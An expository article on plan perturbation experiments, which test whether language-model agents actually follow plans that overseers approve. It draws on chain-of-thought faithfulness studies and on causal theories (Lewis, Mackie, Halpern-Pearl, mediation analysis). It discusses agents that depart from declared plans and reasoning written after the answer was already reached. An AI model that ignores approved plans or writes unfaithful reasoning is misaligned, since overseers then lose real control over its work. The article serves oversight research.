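# Necessity, sufficiency and overdetermination in plan perturbation experiments on language models

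## Altering a plan to see whether a language model follows it

A plan perturbation experiment tests whether a language model follows its plan. The experimenter removes, replaces or edits the plan, runs the model again on the same task and checks whether the result changes. A plan here is an explicit set of steps or intermediate results meant to guide the rest of the work. The executor is the model that carries out the task with the plan in its context, or an agent built on such a model that acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser.

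People increasingly supervise agents by approving plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a plan mode in which the agent explores the code and writes a proposal but ordinarily cannot edit source files until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan first, and can then let the agent carry it out without a prompt before each edit. In Anthropic's lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, engineers store the approved plan as a file and later compare the finished code against it. The lesson describes a shift from watching the agent's edits to reviewing documents after longer autonomous sessions. Outside programming, the user study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) used a daily assistant that turned the steps of a written plan into actions such as creating an alarm, and people could approve or change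 the outcome of each step.

The approver may also be another model. Either way, the approver controls the executor through the plan. If the executor would do the same thing regardless of the plan, approval adds nothing, even when the work turns out well, and it won't stop the executor when the plan rules out something the executor does by default.

### The basic test and its usual reading

The simplest version of this experiment compares two runs of the same task. In one, the executor sees the approved plan. In the other, the experimenter has deleted the plan, dropped a step or substituted a different text. If the results differ more than repeated runs on identical input do, the plan affected the result. Experimenters usually conclude from a null effect, meaning no detectable change in the measured result, that the executor ignored the plan.

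The test comes from research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. They counted how often the final answer stayed the same, and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had reached its conclusion before writing the reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) adapted both measures and took a changed answer to show that the model is not ignoring its reasoning.

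The original results varied widely by task. On three sets of science questions, the model was 82 to 96% accurate without written reasoning, and the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers. On a set of algebra problems, where accuracy without reasoning was 28%, it changed more than 60%. Across all eight tasks, those with higher accuracy without reasoning were also more resistant to truncation, with only one task slightly out of order. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a model may rely more on its reasoning when it cannot do the task without it. They also cautioned that reasoning written after the conclusion is not necessarily unfaithful.

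In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) draw the inference more firmly. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time across sixteen models and up to six tasks. They call reasoning "decorative" where deletions rarely change the answer and writing the reasoning does not raise accuracy. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, 0.1% of deletions changed its answer. But a model that gains no accuracy from reasoning can already do the task without it, so the label applies to exactly the tasks where an unchanged answer is least informative about whether the model follows its written reasoning.

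*AgentPerturb* (2026) includes a robustness test that drops an essential step from an agent's plan notes or puts in a wrong tool name. If the agent still finishes the job, the null effect counts as a good result for robustness, but an overseer who relies on the notes to control the agent might find it worrying.

### Plans that the model wrote itself

Much of the evidence in this field concerns text that the model writes itself, such as reasoning steps, grading rubrics and program execution traces, and applying it to supplied plans requires some care. A supplied plan can contain facts or choices that the executor would not have arrived at, and deleting the plan removes them. A self-written plan comes from the same model's reading of the same task as the answer, so the two will tend to agree even if the executor does not use the plan.

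In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied checklists, rubrics and similar structures that a doctor or teacher might correct before the model gives its verdict. They stress that a final answer agreeing with such a text does not show that the model relied on it. On one benchmark of fact-checking questions, their models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist.

Deleting a plan is also a less clean test when the model wrote the plan itself. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had agents write a plan early in a simulated household task. The agents restated parts of the plan in later turns, so deleting the original could leave a copy behind. A correct later action may also follow from the agent's latest observation, so they argue that one cannot tell from task success whether the agent still depends on its plan.

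A plan that an agent drafts is still self-written, for causal purposes, even if a user approves it unchanged. Only the user's corrections come from outside the agent, and the overseer has most reason to test whether the agent follows them.

### An executor that rarely needs the plan

In a hypothetical case, an executor repairs faults in a company's software. Its unaided success rate, the share of tasks it completes without a plan, is 90%. An engineer approves a plan for each of 100 repairs, and a repair counts as successful if the software then passes its tests.

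Deleting a model's plans and comparing success rates can fail to show whether the model was following them. Suppose the executor follows every plan exactly and completes 92 repairs. When the experimenter deletes the plans and reruns the same tasks, the executor searches the code, finds the faults itself and completes 90. An executor that had ignored the plans all along would complete about 90 repairs with or without them. Telling the two cases apart requires distinguishing a drop of two repairs from no drop, and chance variation between runs can easily produce a difference of two.

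More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the difficulty. Even if the plans made all 100 repairs succeed, they would raise the success rate by only ten percentage points. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) gives the general rule that a plan can raise the probability of an outcome by at most one minus the outcome's probability without the plan, here 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The drop in success after deleting the plans measures how much the executor gains from having them, but an executor can gain little from a plan and still follow it at every step.

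Basu and Chakraborty reject the possibility that a model has several routes to its answer, but their calculation reverses an inequality. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes, each enough for the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most one of them, so at most a fraction 1/*k* of deletions should change the answer. From GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% they infer at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number for judging a review. But if the rate is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most one divided by the rate, so 0.1% is compatible with any number of routes up to 1,000. Two routes are enough for the answer to survive a deletion, because when one breaks, the other still leads to the answer.

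### Explanations of a null effect

If the repairs come out the same with and without the plans, any of the following may be true.

1. The executor ignored the plan.
2. The executor used the plan while its own route also operated. The plan identified the faulty file, the executor's own search turned up the same file, and either would have led to the repair.
3. The executor used the plan, and a fallback took over once the plan was gone. With the plan in view it did no searching of its own. Real coding agents have such fallbacks: without a plan they revert to workflows learned in training, as Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found in *From Plan to Action* (2026).
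4. The plan was available but idle. The executor searched first and found the fault, though it would have turned to the plan if the search had failed.
5. Opposing effects cancelled. The plans rescued five repairs that the executor would otherwise have failed and spoiled five that it would have managed, so they decided ten outcomes and left the total unchanged.
6. The measurement was too coarse or too small to register the effect.

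The differences matter to an overseer because the approved plan governed the original run under the third explanation but not under the fourth. Under the third, deleting the plan triggered a different process. Philosophers of causation have studied both patterns for decades, along with cases in which two causes operate together.

The deletion itself can also cause cancellation. Mehta and Datta point out that deleting a plan changes the length and layout of the model's input as well as its content, and that these side effects may amplify or offset one another.

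In a study by Li and colleagues, a plan strongly affected a model's actions without changing its measured success rate. They gave models simulated customer-service tasks with plans that put one of two lookups first. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 84.4% of the retail tasks both with no plan and with a plan that put the first lookup ahead. Yet reversing the order in the plan shifted the model's choice of lookup by 97.8 percentage points, so the plan controlled this early decision almost completely. The comparison of success rates covers only fifteen tasks with three runs each, so a real benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

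Small samples can hide a plan's effect. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared task-specific plans with the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. In the pooled results for four models, the real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points. For one of the four, Kimi, success fell by 1.45 points over 69 matched pairs of runs, which looks like a null effect. But the 90% interval runs from −11.6 to +8.7 points, so it includes the full pooled gain as well as a larger loss.

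### Adherence, dependence, necessity and sufficiency

The word "follow" covers several relations between a plan and a result, and one example, a software repair, is enough to distinguish them. Suppose invoices show the wrong date, and the approved plan is to run the failing test, correct the time-zone setting in the billing configuration, and run the test again.

Adherence is agreement between the executor's actions and the plan's steps, whatever caused it. An executor that takes the three steps in order adheres fully, even if it would have taken them without a plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, applied a strict version of this measure to agents that wrote their own plans. A rule-based checker required a matching action for every step it could score, in the declared order, but allowed extra actions in between. When only the plan's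 text constrained the agents, they passed in 12 to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the plan had over ten steps, they passed in no more than about a third of runs. Scores like these show that agents departed from their plans, but a high score would not show why the actions matched.

Counterfactual dependence means that the result would have been different had the plan been different. The executor's choice of file depends on the plan if, for example, a plan that pointed to the invoice template would have led the executor to edit that template instead.

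A plan is necessary for a result if, in the circumstances, the result would not have occurred without it. The plan is necessary for the repair if the billing configuration is somewhere the executor would never have searched. When the executor succeeds 90% of the time without the plan, the plan can be necessary for only about ten repairs in a hundred.

A plan is sufficient if it can produce the result when the executor cannot reach that result on its own. For example, an executor without search tools will still correct the date if the plan identifies the time-zone setting, but not if the plan is to "find and fix the fault". Basu and Chakraborty use the word more loosely. They show the model the question and one sentence of its reasoning, and count the sentence as sufficient if the model gives the same answer. Almost any sentence will pass this test if the model can answer from the question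 alone.

Necessity and dependence are easy to confuse because both concern what the model would have done otherwise. Necessity compares the plan with no plan, while dependence compares it with a different plan. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, on 96 retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could usefully look up either of two records first. It chose record A in 90.89% of runs when the plan put A first, in 84.90% with no plan, and in 0.26% when the plan put B first. Deleting the A-first plan therefore lowered the rate of choosing A by about six percentage points, while replacing it with the B-first plan lowered the rate by more than ninety. The plan was seldom necessary for the model to choose A, even though the choice depended strongly on which record the plan put first.

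## When removing a cause changes nothing: overdetermination and preemption

Deleting a plan and rerunning the task checks whether the plan was necessary for the result. This is the but-for test of causation used in law. The test fails when something else would have produced the same result without the plan. Philosophers call such cases redundant causation, and they have spent half a century trying to define "cause" in a way that accounts for them. Their cases match three of the explanations of a null effect: two routes operating together, a fallback that takes over, and an idle plan.

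### Causation as a chain of dependence

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built his account on Hume's remark that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. An event *e* depends causally on an event *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*. To judge this, Lewis considered the possible situation without *c* that is most like the actual one, normally one that matches real history until just before *c*. On Lewis's account, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, because causation requires only a chain of events from *c* to *e* in which each event depends on the one before.

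The chain of dependence deals with preemption. Suppose an executor detects that it has a plan and therefore never starts a search. It edits the file that the plan names, and the repair succeeds. Without the plan, it would have searched and succeeded anyway, so success does not depend on the plan. But success does depend on the edit, because no search was under way to make up for a missing edit. The edit in turn depends on the plan, so the plan is a cause.

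On Lewis's account, if the edit had been missing, the plan would still have been there and would still have kept the backup search from running. He rejected reasoning backward from the absence of an intermediate event to the absence of its earlier cause, which here would imply that the search would have run.

This solution works only if the plan's presence alone suppresses the search. If the executor searches whenever acting on the plan fails, success no longer depends on the edit, which breaks the chain. A coding agent that reruns the tests after each change and continues until they pass may well behave this way.

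### Harder cases

In early preemption, as Bernstein defines it in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, one process stops another before the second is complete. In late preemption, both processes are under way, and one produces the effect before the other can. The standard example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's, an instant behind, flies through the space where the bottle stood. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw at any point along her rock's path, because Billy's rock is always close behind. An agent system would have the same structure if it ran two copies of the executor in parallel, one working from the plan and one searching, and stopped at the first patch to pass the tests. According to Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, late preemption looked so intractable that Lewis gave up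 his original analysis.

In symmetric overdetermination, the two rocks strike together. Schaffer (2003) describes such causes as "causally on a par", meaning that neither arrives first or knocks the other off course. Lewis set these cases aside in 1973 because he had no firm opinion about them. Researchers studying plans cannot do the same, since it is not unusual for an executor's search to turn up the file the plan names.

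*Trumping Preemption* (Schaffer, 2000) describes another case. By a law of magic, the first spell cast on any day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn the prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Nothing interrupts Morgana's spell, yet Merlin's seems to be the cause. *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) gives a more everyday version, in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the higher rank when orders conflict. Similarly, an executor might receive a plan and a file of standing instructions that both contain an instruction to correct the time-zone setting, and give the plan priority if the two conflict.

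Philosophers dispute whether trumping is a separate kind of causation. Bernstein argues that it is either early preemption, if the mechanism selects one process at the start and shuts the other off, or overdetermination, if the mechanism waits until both have arrived. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also sees little reason to count it as preemption. For an executor, the answer depends partly on when the model determines which instruction has priority, and deleting the plan will not show that.

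### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

Mackie's older approach, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), starts from sufficiency. He gave the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. A typical plan is also an INUS condition. Together with access to the code and a competent executor, it is enough for the repair, but the repair could also come about in other ways.

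Mackie thought that when people say one thing caused another on a particular occasion, they often also imply that no other sufficient condition was present. Overdetermination violates this requirement. If the plan and the search were each sufficient for the repair, neither counts as its cause, because the other was also present. Mackie allowed exceptions. In his fire example, the experts also trace the fire's actual course and rule out other conditions sufficient for a fire that took *that* course, which already describes the result more finely.

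Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually held. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the test to a 1985 article by Wright and notes that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had already developed a largely identical one. A condition has to be necessary only within its own set, even if another sufficient set was also present. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, call this "weak necessity" and contrast it with the strong necessity of the but-for test. If the plan and the search both identify the faulty file, each belongs to a sufficient set, so both are causes.

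The NESS test has more trouble with preemption. If "sufficient" means that the conditions and the laws of nature together guarantee the result, then an executor that can solve the task unaided is guaranteed to succeed, and its ability counts as a cause even on a run where the executor didn't use it. *Causation As Influence* raises this objection against the simplest law-based analyses, arguing that the preempted backup belongs to a minimal sufficient set but is not a cause. A defender can require *causal* sufficiency, meaning that the process actually ran through to the result, but that makes the definition of "cause" circular. Fumerton and Kress (2001) examined this contrast between lawful and causal sufficiency in *Causation and the Law*.

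### Three models of an executor

Structural equations make the differences exact. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and it still holds when an experimenter sets those others. Each variable is 1 or 0. P is 1 if the plan is present, B if the model can solve the task unaided, F if it acts on the plan, O if it acts on its own route, and S if it succeeds.

- **Double-route model (a):** S = P or B. Both routes operate.
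- **Fallback model (b):** F = P; O = B and not F; S = F or O. The executor acts on the plan and would use its own route only if it did not.
- **Idle-plan model (c):** O = B; F = P and not O; S = F or O. The executor tries its own route first and would turn to the plan only if that failed.

In the original run, the executor has a plan but could have succeeded without it, so P = 1 and B = 1. Success follows in all three models. Deleting the plan sets P to 0, and success still follows in all three.

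Substituting the equations for F and O into the equation for S gives S = P or B in each model, so no experiment that varies only the plan and the executor's ability, and records only success, can tell the models apart. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) makes the same point with a private who receives orders to charge from a general and a major. In one of the paper's models either order makes him charge, while in the other the general's order stops the major's from taking effect. The private behaves identically in both models under every combination of orders, but either order counts as a cause in the first and only the general's does in the second.

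### The Halpern-Pearl definitions applied

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation for such models in 2001, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Both versions apply the but-for test after fixing some of the other variables. Both also require that the cause and the result actually occurred and that the cause contains no unnecessary part. They differ in the values at which these variables may be fixed.

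Under the original definition, one divides the variables into a group W, to be fixed, and a group Z, which contains the candidate cause. The candidate is a cause if there is some setting of W that passes two checks:

1. Changing the candidate, with W at that setting, makes the result disappear.
2. Restoring the candidate, with W still at that setting, brings the result back, and it stays even if one also returns any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

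Under the modified definition, W may take only the values it had in the actual run. The second check then always passes, because restoring the candidate returns every variable to its value in that run.

In the double-route model, the original definition lets us set B to 0. Deleting the plan then produces failure and restoring it produces success, so the plan is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the executor's ability. Under the modified definition, B has to stay at 1, and the executor still succeeds without the plan. Only changing P and B together produces failure, so the pair is the cause and the plan is only *part of a cause*. Halpern finds the same difference between the definitions for a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start.

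In the actual run of the fallback model, F = 1 and O = 0. If we hold O at 0 and delete the plan, F falls to 0 and so does S. The plan is therefore a cause under the modified definition, and under the original one too, since restoring the plan restores success. The unused ability B is not a cause under either definition. It fails the modified definition because removing it makes no difference while F is 1. Under the original definition, we could first set P to 0 so that success depends on B, but returning O to its actual value of 0 then produces failure even with B present, so the second check fails. Halpern uses the same equations for Suzy and Billy, with Suzy's throw in place of the plan.

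In the idle-plan model, O = 1 and F = 0. With O held at 1, the executor still succeeds after the plan is deleted, and holding F at 0 does not change that, so the plan is not a cause under the modified definition. It is not a cause under the original definition either. Setting B to 0 does make the outcome depend on the plan, because deleting the plan then gives failure and restoring it gives success. But the second check also requires success when F returns to its actual value of 0, and the executor fails when both routes are at 0. Both definitions identify the executor's ability as the cause.

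| | Double-route (a) | Fallback (b) | Idle-plan (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan deleted | success | success | success |
| Plan deleted, own route held as in the original run | success | failure | success |
| Plan deleted, own route switched off | failure | failure | failure |
| Plan's status, original definition | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Plan's status, modified definition | part of a cause | cause | not a cause |

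### Blocking the fallback while removing the plan

An experimenter can hold O at its actual value. Suppose the log of the original run shows that the executor read the plan, opened the billing configuration and made the edit without searching. The experimenter reruns the task without the plan and with the search tools disabled. If the repair now fails, the plan was a cause of the earlier success.

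If the repair still succeeds without the plan and with the search tool disabled, the plan may have had no effect, or the executor may have found the fault another way. It could have guessed the faulty file from the name of the failing test or recalled the fault from its training data.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same device to a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and refused her, and if her score had been better, it would still have refused her without checking. Neither change alone alters the outcome, so neither her gender nor her credit score is a cause under the but-for test. But Alice never actually failed a credit check, and if we hold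 that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. Causal mediation analysis holds intermediate variables fixed in a similar way to define natural direct and indirect effects.

The experimenter must check the log before blocking the model's own route, because the block must reproduce what that route did in the original run. In the idle-plan model the search ran, so holding it fixed means letting it run again or replaying its findings. If the experimenter disables search whether or not it originally ran, all three models will fail without the plan and succeed with it. These results show that the plan is sufficient when the model's own route is unavailable, but an idle plan would produce the same results. If the model's own route is internal recall, the log may contain no trace of it. Even single components of a neural network can have backups of this kind.

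A further run, with the search disabled and the plan in place, tests whether the block has side effects. In the fallback equations, setting O to the value it already had changes nothing. But a real block might also prevent the executor from opening the file that the plan names, and the failure after deletion would then be weak evidence about the plan.

The definitions also assume that the same inputs always give the same result, whereas a language model can produce different runs from identical input. Urbaniak and colleagues adapt them to probabilistic systems. Halpern's definition requires at least one set of variables that reveals a dependence when held fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over many sets to get a graded score. They prove that, under stated conditions, this score is positive exactly when the candidate is a cause in Halpern's sense. Their method needs a causal model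 of the system to simulate the alternatives, and someone would first have to build one for a coding agent.

### Describing the result more finely

A defender of the simple deletion test could reply that "success" is too loose a description of the result. Without Suzy's throw, a different rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Without the plan, the executor would have read a dozen files before making the edit. If the result is defined as the exact sequence of actions, it does depend on the plan.

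The reply has some merit. If we describe the result by the pair (F, O) instead of S, deleting the plan changes the pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the fallback model but leaves it at (0, 1) in the idle-plan model. An experimenter can therefore distinguish these two models by comparing action logs, without blocking anything, provided that the two routes leave different traces.

Lewis considered this strategy and came to reject its simplest form. People ordinarily allow that the same event could have happened a little later or slightly differently, so they cannot treat every small delay as replacing one event with another just to make a theory of causation work. In *Causation As Influence* he stopped asking whether the same event would have occurred and instead compared "alterations", which are very precisely specified versions of an event or close alternatives to it. One event *influences* another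 if, across a substantial range of alterations to the first, the second would have changed correspondingly, and one event causes another if a chain of such influence connects them.

Altering a cause instead of deleting it handles trumping, where a major and a sergeant shout the same order and deleting either order changes nothing. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, while the same change to the sergeant's order would have made almost no difference. The equivalent test for an executor is to substitute plans that name different files and check whether the edits change to match. Lewis had already connected this pattern of dependence with control in 1973. On his account, a person controls an outcome if, over a fairly wide range of alternatives, the outcome depends on what the person does, and what the person does depends on what they want. An overseer who approves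 plans wants roughly this kind of control.

Lewis recognised that describing an effect more finely produces many spurious causes. A heavy dinner slows the absorption of a poison and so changes the exact time of death, and a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock. Similarly, deleting an idle plan shortens the model's input, which can reorder a few harmless commands. Lewis's answer was that real causes usually make a much larger difference. An experimenter can therefore compare the change from deleting the plan with the change from deleting irrelevant text of the same length.

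The opposite failure occurs when the two routes involve the same actions. If the executor would have taken the plan's steps by default, the logs with and without the plan will match even if the plan was guiding the work. Describing the actions in more detail does not restore their dependence on the plan. Such cases are probably common, because a sensible plan for a routine repair tends to resemble what a competent executor would do anyway.

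A change in the sequence of commands shows that the plan affected how the executor worked, which may not be what the overseer wanted to know. The change matters if the plan was meant to keep the executor out of certain files, but not if it was only meant to get the repair done. Experimenters should decide how to describe the outcome before the runs, because almost any deletion changes something at a fine enough level of detail.

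Influence also has counterexamples. In a case that Lewis takes from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors Jones's brain and will intervene if he is about to stray from the behaviour she wants. He does not stray, so she does nothing. Jones's initial brain state caused his behaviour, although no change to it would have changed what he did. Similarly, if an executor checks each plan against the code and discards faulty ones, it will repair the right file whatever file the edited plan names, even if the correct plan guided the original run.

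Lewis answered by tracing influence in steps, from the initial state to a later point when the neuroscientist has already decided not to intervene, and from there to the behaviour. Jovanović argues that a counterexample of Ned Hall's is more serious than one of Schaffer's because it has no such steps. Schaffer replied to Lewis in *Causation, influence, and effluence* that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. His example is Pam, who electrocutes Vic by pressing a button. She plainly caused his death, even if how she pressed the button made no difference to it.

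### The choice of variables

Critics of structural equations rightly object that the verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Adding one variable to the double-route model is enough to change the verdicts. We can add D, for the executor's own route working alone, so that D = B and not P, and rewrite success as S = P or D. Apart from the names, these are the equations of the fallback model. In the actual run D is 0. If we hold D at 0 and delete the plan, S becomes 0. The plan is now a full cause under the modified definition, and the executor's ability is not part of any cause.

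Halpern makes the same change to his forest fire model and considers the resulting shift a virtue, because including the variable shows an interest in how the fire came about. For an executor, a firmer reply is that a variable belongs in the model if it stands for something an experimenter can record and set separately. In the fallback model, O stands for a search that did not happen, so holding it at 0 leaves the executor's own route as it was. In a double-route run, the search did happen, so keeping D at 0 after deleting the plan preserves a label but changes the process by suppressing that search.

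What counts as a cause also depends on the values each variable can take. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the modified definition, Jane is part of the cause of his death if Julie's only alternative was to give half a lethal dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that Jane's status should depend on options that Julie did not take. Similarly, if a plan supplied half of the information needed for a repair and the executor's search supplied all of it, whether the plan counted as part of the cause would depend on whether the experimenter's weakest setting for the search was "off" or "half as good".

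People can agree on the equations and still disagree about what counts as a cause. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which has the same form as the double-route model. The original definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival and the modified one counts it as part of a cause, but Halpern thinks most people would say it was not a cause at all. A rule in a plan that forbids deleting the database is like the antidote if the executor had no tendency to delete it. Removing the rule changes nothing, though an overseer may still want to keep it as a safeguard.

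In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations" and proposed adding assumptions about what normally happens. These assumptions create a difficulty for the fallback model. In an example of Hall's, an engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Few people would call the flip a cause of the arrival, but it counts as one under the modified definition if each track has its own variable. The equations are then the same as those of the fallback model for an executor that can solve the task unaided. Halpern rules out the flip as a cause because a train that fails to take the left-hand track when the switch points left is abnormal. By the same argument, an executor that has no plan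 and does not search is abnormal, and the plan merely selected one of two ways to succeed.

If so, the blocked rerun does not settle whether the plan caused the *success*. The cause of the route is easier to identify. In the fallback model, deleting the plan changes F, whether the executor acted on the plan, from 1 to 0, so the plan passes the ordinary but-for test as a cause of F with nothing held fixed. An overseer who approved the plan to have the work done in a particular way can test whether it had that effect without deciding whether the plan is more like Suzy's rock or the engineer's switch.

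## Effects that pass through the plan and effects that bypass it

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of one variable on another into a part that runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Epidemiologists typically use it to estimate, for example, how much of the benefit of quitting smoking comes from lower blood pressure. Information about a task can help an executor succeed by shaping the plan that guides its work, or the executor can use the information directly. Halpern's definitions identify what caused the outcome of a single run, whereas mediation analysis estimates effect sizes that an experimenter can average over many tasks.

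Suppose one model, the planner, plans software repairs and another, the executor, carries them out. T is 1 if both models have the information needed to find the fault, such as the bug report and the output of the failing test, and 0 if neither has it. M is 1 if the plan identifies the fault, and Y is 1 if the repair succeeds. The planner identifies the fault exactly when it has this information, so M(1) = 1 and M(0) = 0. Even at T = 0 the executor can open and edit files, because otherwise it couldn't carry out even a perfect plan.

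### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(t, m) be the result when the experimenter sets the information to t and the plan to m. Each of the following four effects is the average of the difference shown, taken over a set of tasks.

- **Total effect:** TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). This is what the information achieves by all routes together.
- **Controlled direct effect:** CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m). The experimenter holds the plan at a chosen value m and varies only the executor's information.
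- **Natural direct effect:** NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The executor gets the information but works with the plan that an uninformed planner would have written.
- **Natural indirect effect:** NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The executor stays uninformed but gets the plan that an informed planner would have written.

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the natural direct effect, calling it the "pure" direct effect. The name "natural" and the definition of the natural indirect effect (NIE) come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). There is no controlled indirect effect, because an experimenter can block the route through the plan by fixing the plan, but no setting of the plan blocks the direct route.

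Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural effects with a drug that causes headaches. One patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps the patient's aspirin at the untreated level of none. The controlled direct effect is positive if the doctor prescribes aspirin with or without the drug. A doctor deciding what to prescribe alongside the drug needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work without the headaches needs the natural one.

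### Four ways to succeed

The table shows four rules that an executor might follow. The total effect is 1 in every row, since the repair succeeds when both models are informed and fails when neither is.

| Case | Rule for success | NDE | NIE | TE − NDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan bypassed | Y = T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either route enough | Y = T or M | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan only | Y = M | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both needed | Y = T and M | 0 | 0 | 1 |

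The last row fits a plan that names the setting to correct but not its correct value. This executor needs the plan to find the setting and the bug report to find the value.

Perturbing the plan while the task stays intact compares Y(1, 1) with Y(1, 0). This difference equals TE − NDE, because the term Y(0, 0) appears in both effects and cancels:

TE − NDE = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0).

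The effect of deleting the plan is 0 both when the executor bypasses the plan and when either route is enough. The deletion test therefore cannot distinguish an executor that has no use for the plan from one that could succeed with the plan alone. The NIE can, because it measures the plan's effect on an executor that lacks the information. Together, the two measurements distinguish all four cases.

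In linear models, where each variable adds a fixed amount to the result, TE − NDE and the NIE are equal. They differ when the information changes how much the plan matters. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2004) lists every way an individual could respond to a two-valued exposure and a two-valued mediator. There are 64 patterns, or 18 if the exposure never prevents the mediator and neither ever prevents the outcome. The four cases in the table are those of the 18 in which the exposure changes both the mediator and the outcome.

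Epidemiologists often estimate an exposure's effect with and without adjusting for the mediator and treat the difference as the indirect effect. Kaufman and colleagues showed that this method is reliable only if nobody in the population belongs to the "either" or "both" type, even when there is no confounding. For those types, the direct effect depends on the value at which the mediator is held. For example, if either route is enough, the information has a direct effect of 1 when the plan is absent and 0 when it is present.

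A set of real tasks will probably mix the four cases. Suppose an informed executor completes all 100 repairs with correct plans and 90 without them, while an executor with neither information nor a correct plan completes none. Deleting the plans reduces the number of completed repairs by ten, so TE − NDE is 0.10. The other 90 could all be bypass cases or all be cases where either route is enough. The ten lost repairs could likewise be "plan only" or "both needed". So the NIE could be anything from 0 to 1, and more deletion runs would not narrow that range.

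The definition of the natural direct effect also varies between authors. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) defines it with the mediator held at its value *under* treatment, which here is the informed plan. The direct and indirect effects then add up exactly to the total effect. But for an executor with two sufficient routes, the direct effect is 0 under this definition and 1 under Pearl's, so a reader comparing studies has to check which plan was held fixed in each.

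### Pearl's two ratios

*The Mediation Formula* (Pearl, 2011) turns these effects into two ratios. The first, 1 − NDE/TE, measures how far mediation was *necessary* for the response, and the second, NIE/TE, measures how far it was *sufficient*. An executor with two sufficient routes scores 0 on necessity and 1 on sufficiency, while one that needs both the plan and the information scores 1 on necessity and 0 on sufficiency. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) describes the first ratio as the fraction of the response "owed to" mediation and the second as the fraction "explained by" it.

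The ratios can also differ in less extreme cases. In Pearl's example, the direct and mediated routes both raise a score, and the probability of the outcome rises with the score along an S-shaped curve. When the baseline is low, the outcome usually needs contributions from both routes, and his equations give a necessity ratio of about 0.39 and a sufficiency ratio of 0.28. When the baseline is high, one route is often enough, and the ratios are about 0.27 and 0.40. The standard regression method gives a mediated share of one third in both settings.

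The relevant ratio depends on the overseer's purpose. An overseer needs TE − NDE to find out how many repairs would fail if the planner went offline, and the NIE to find out whether the plan could take over if the executor's own search broke down.

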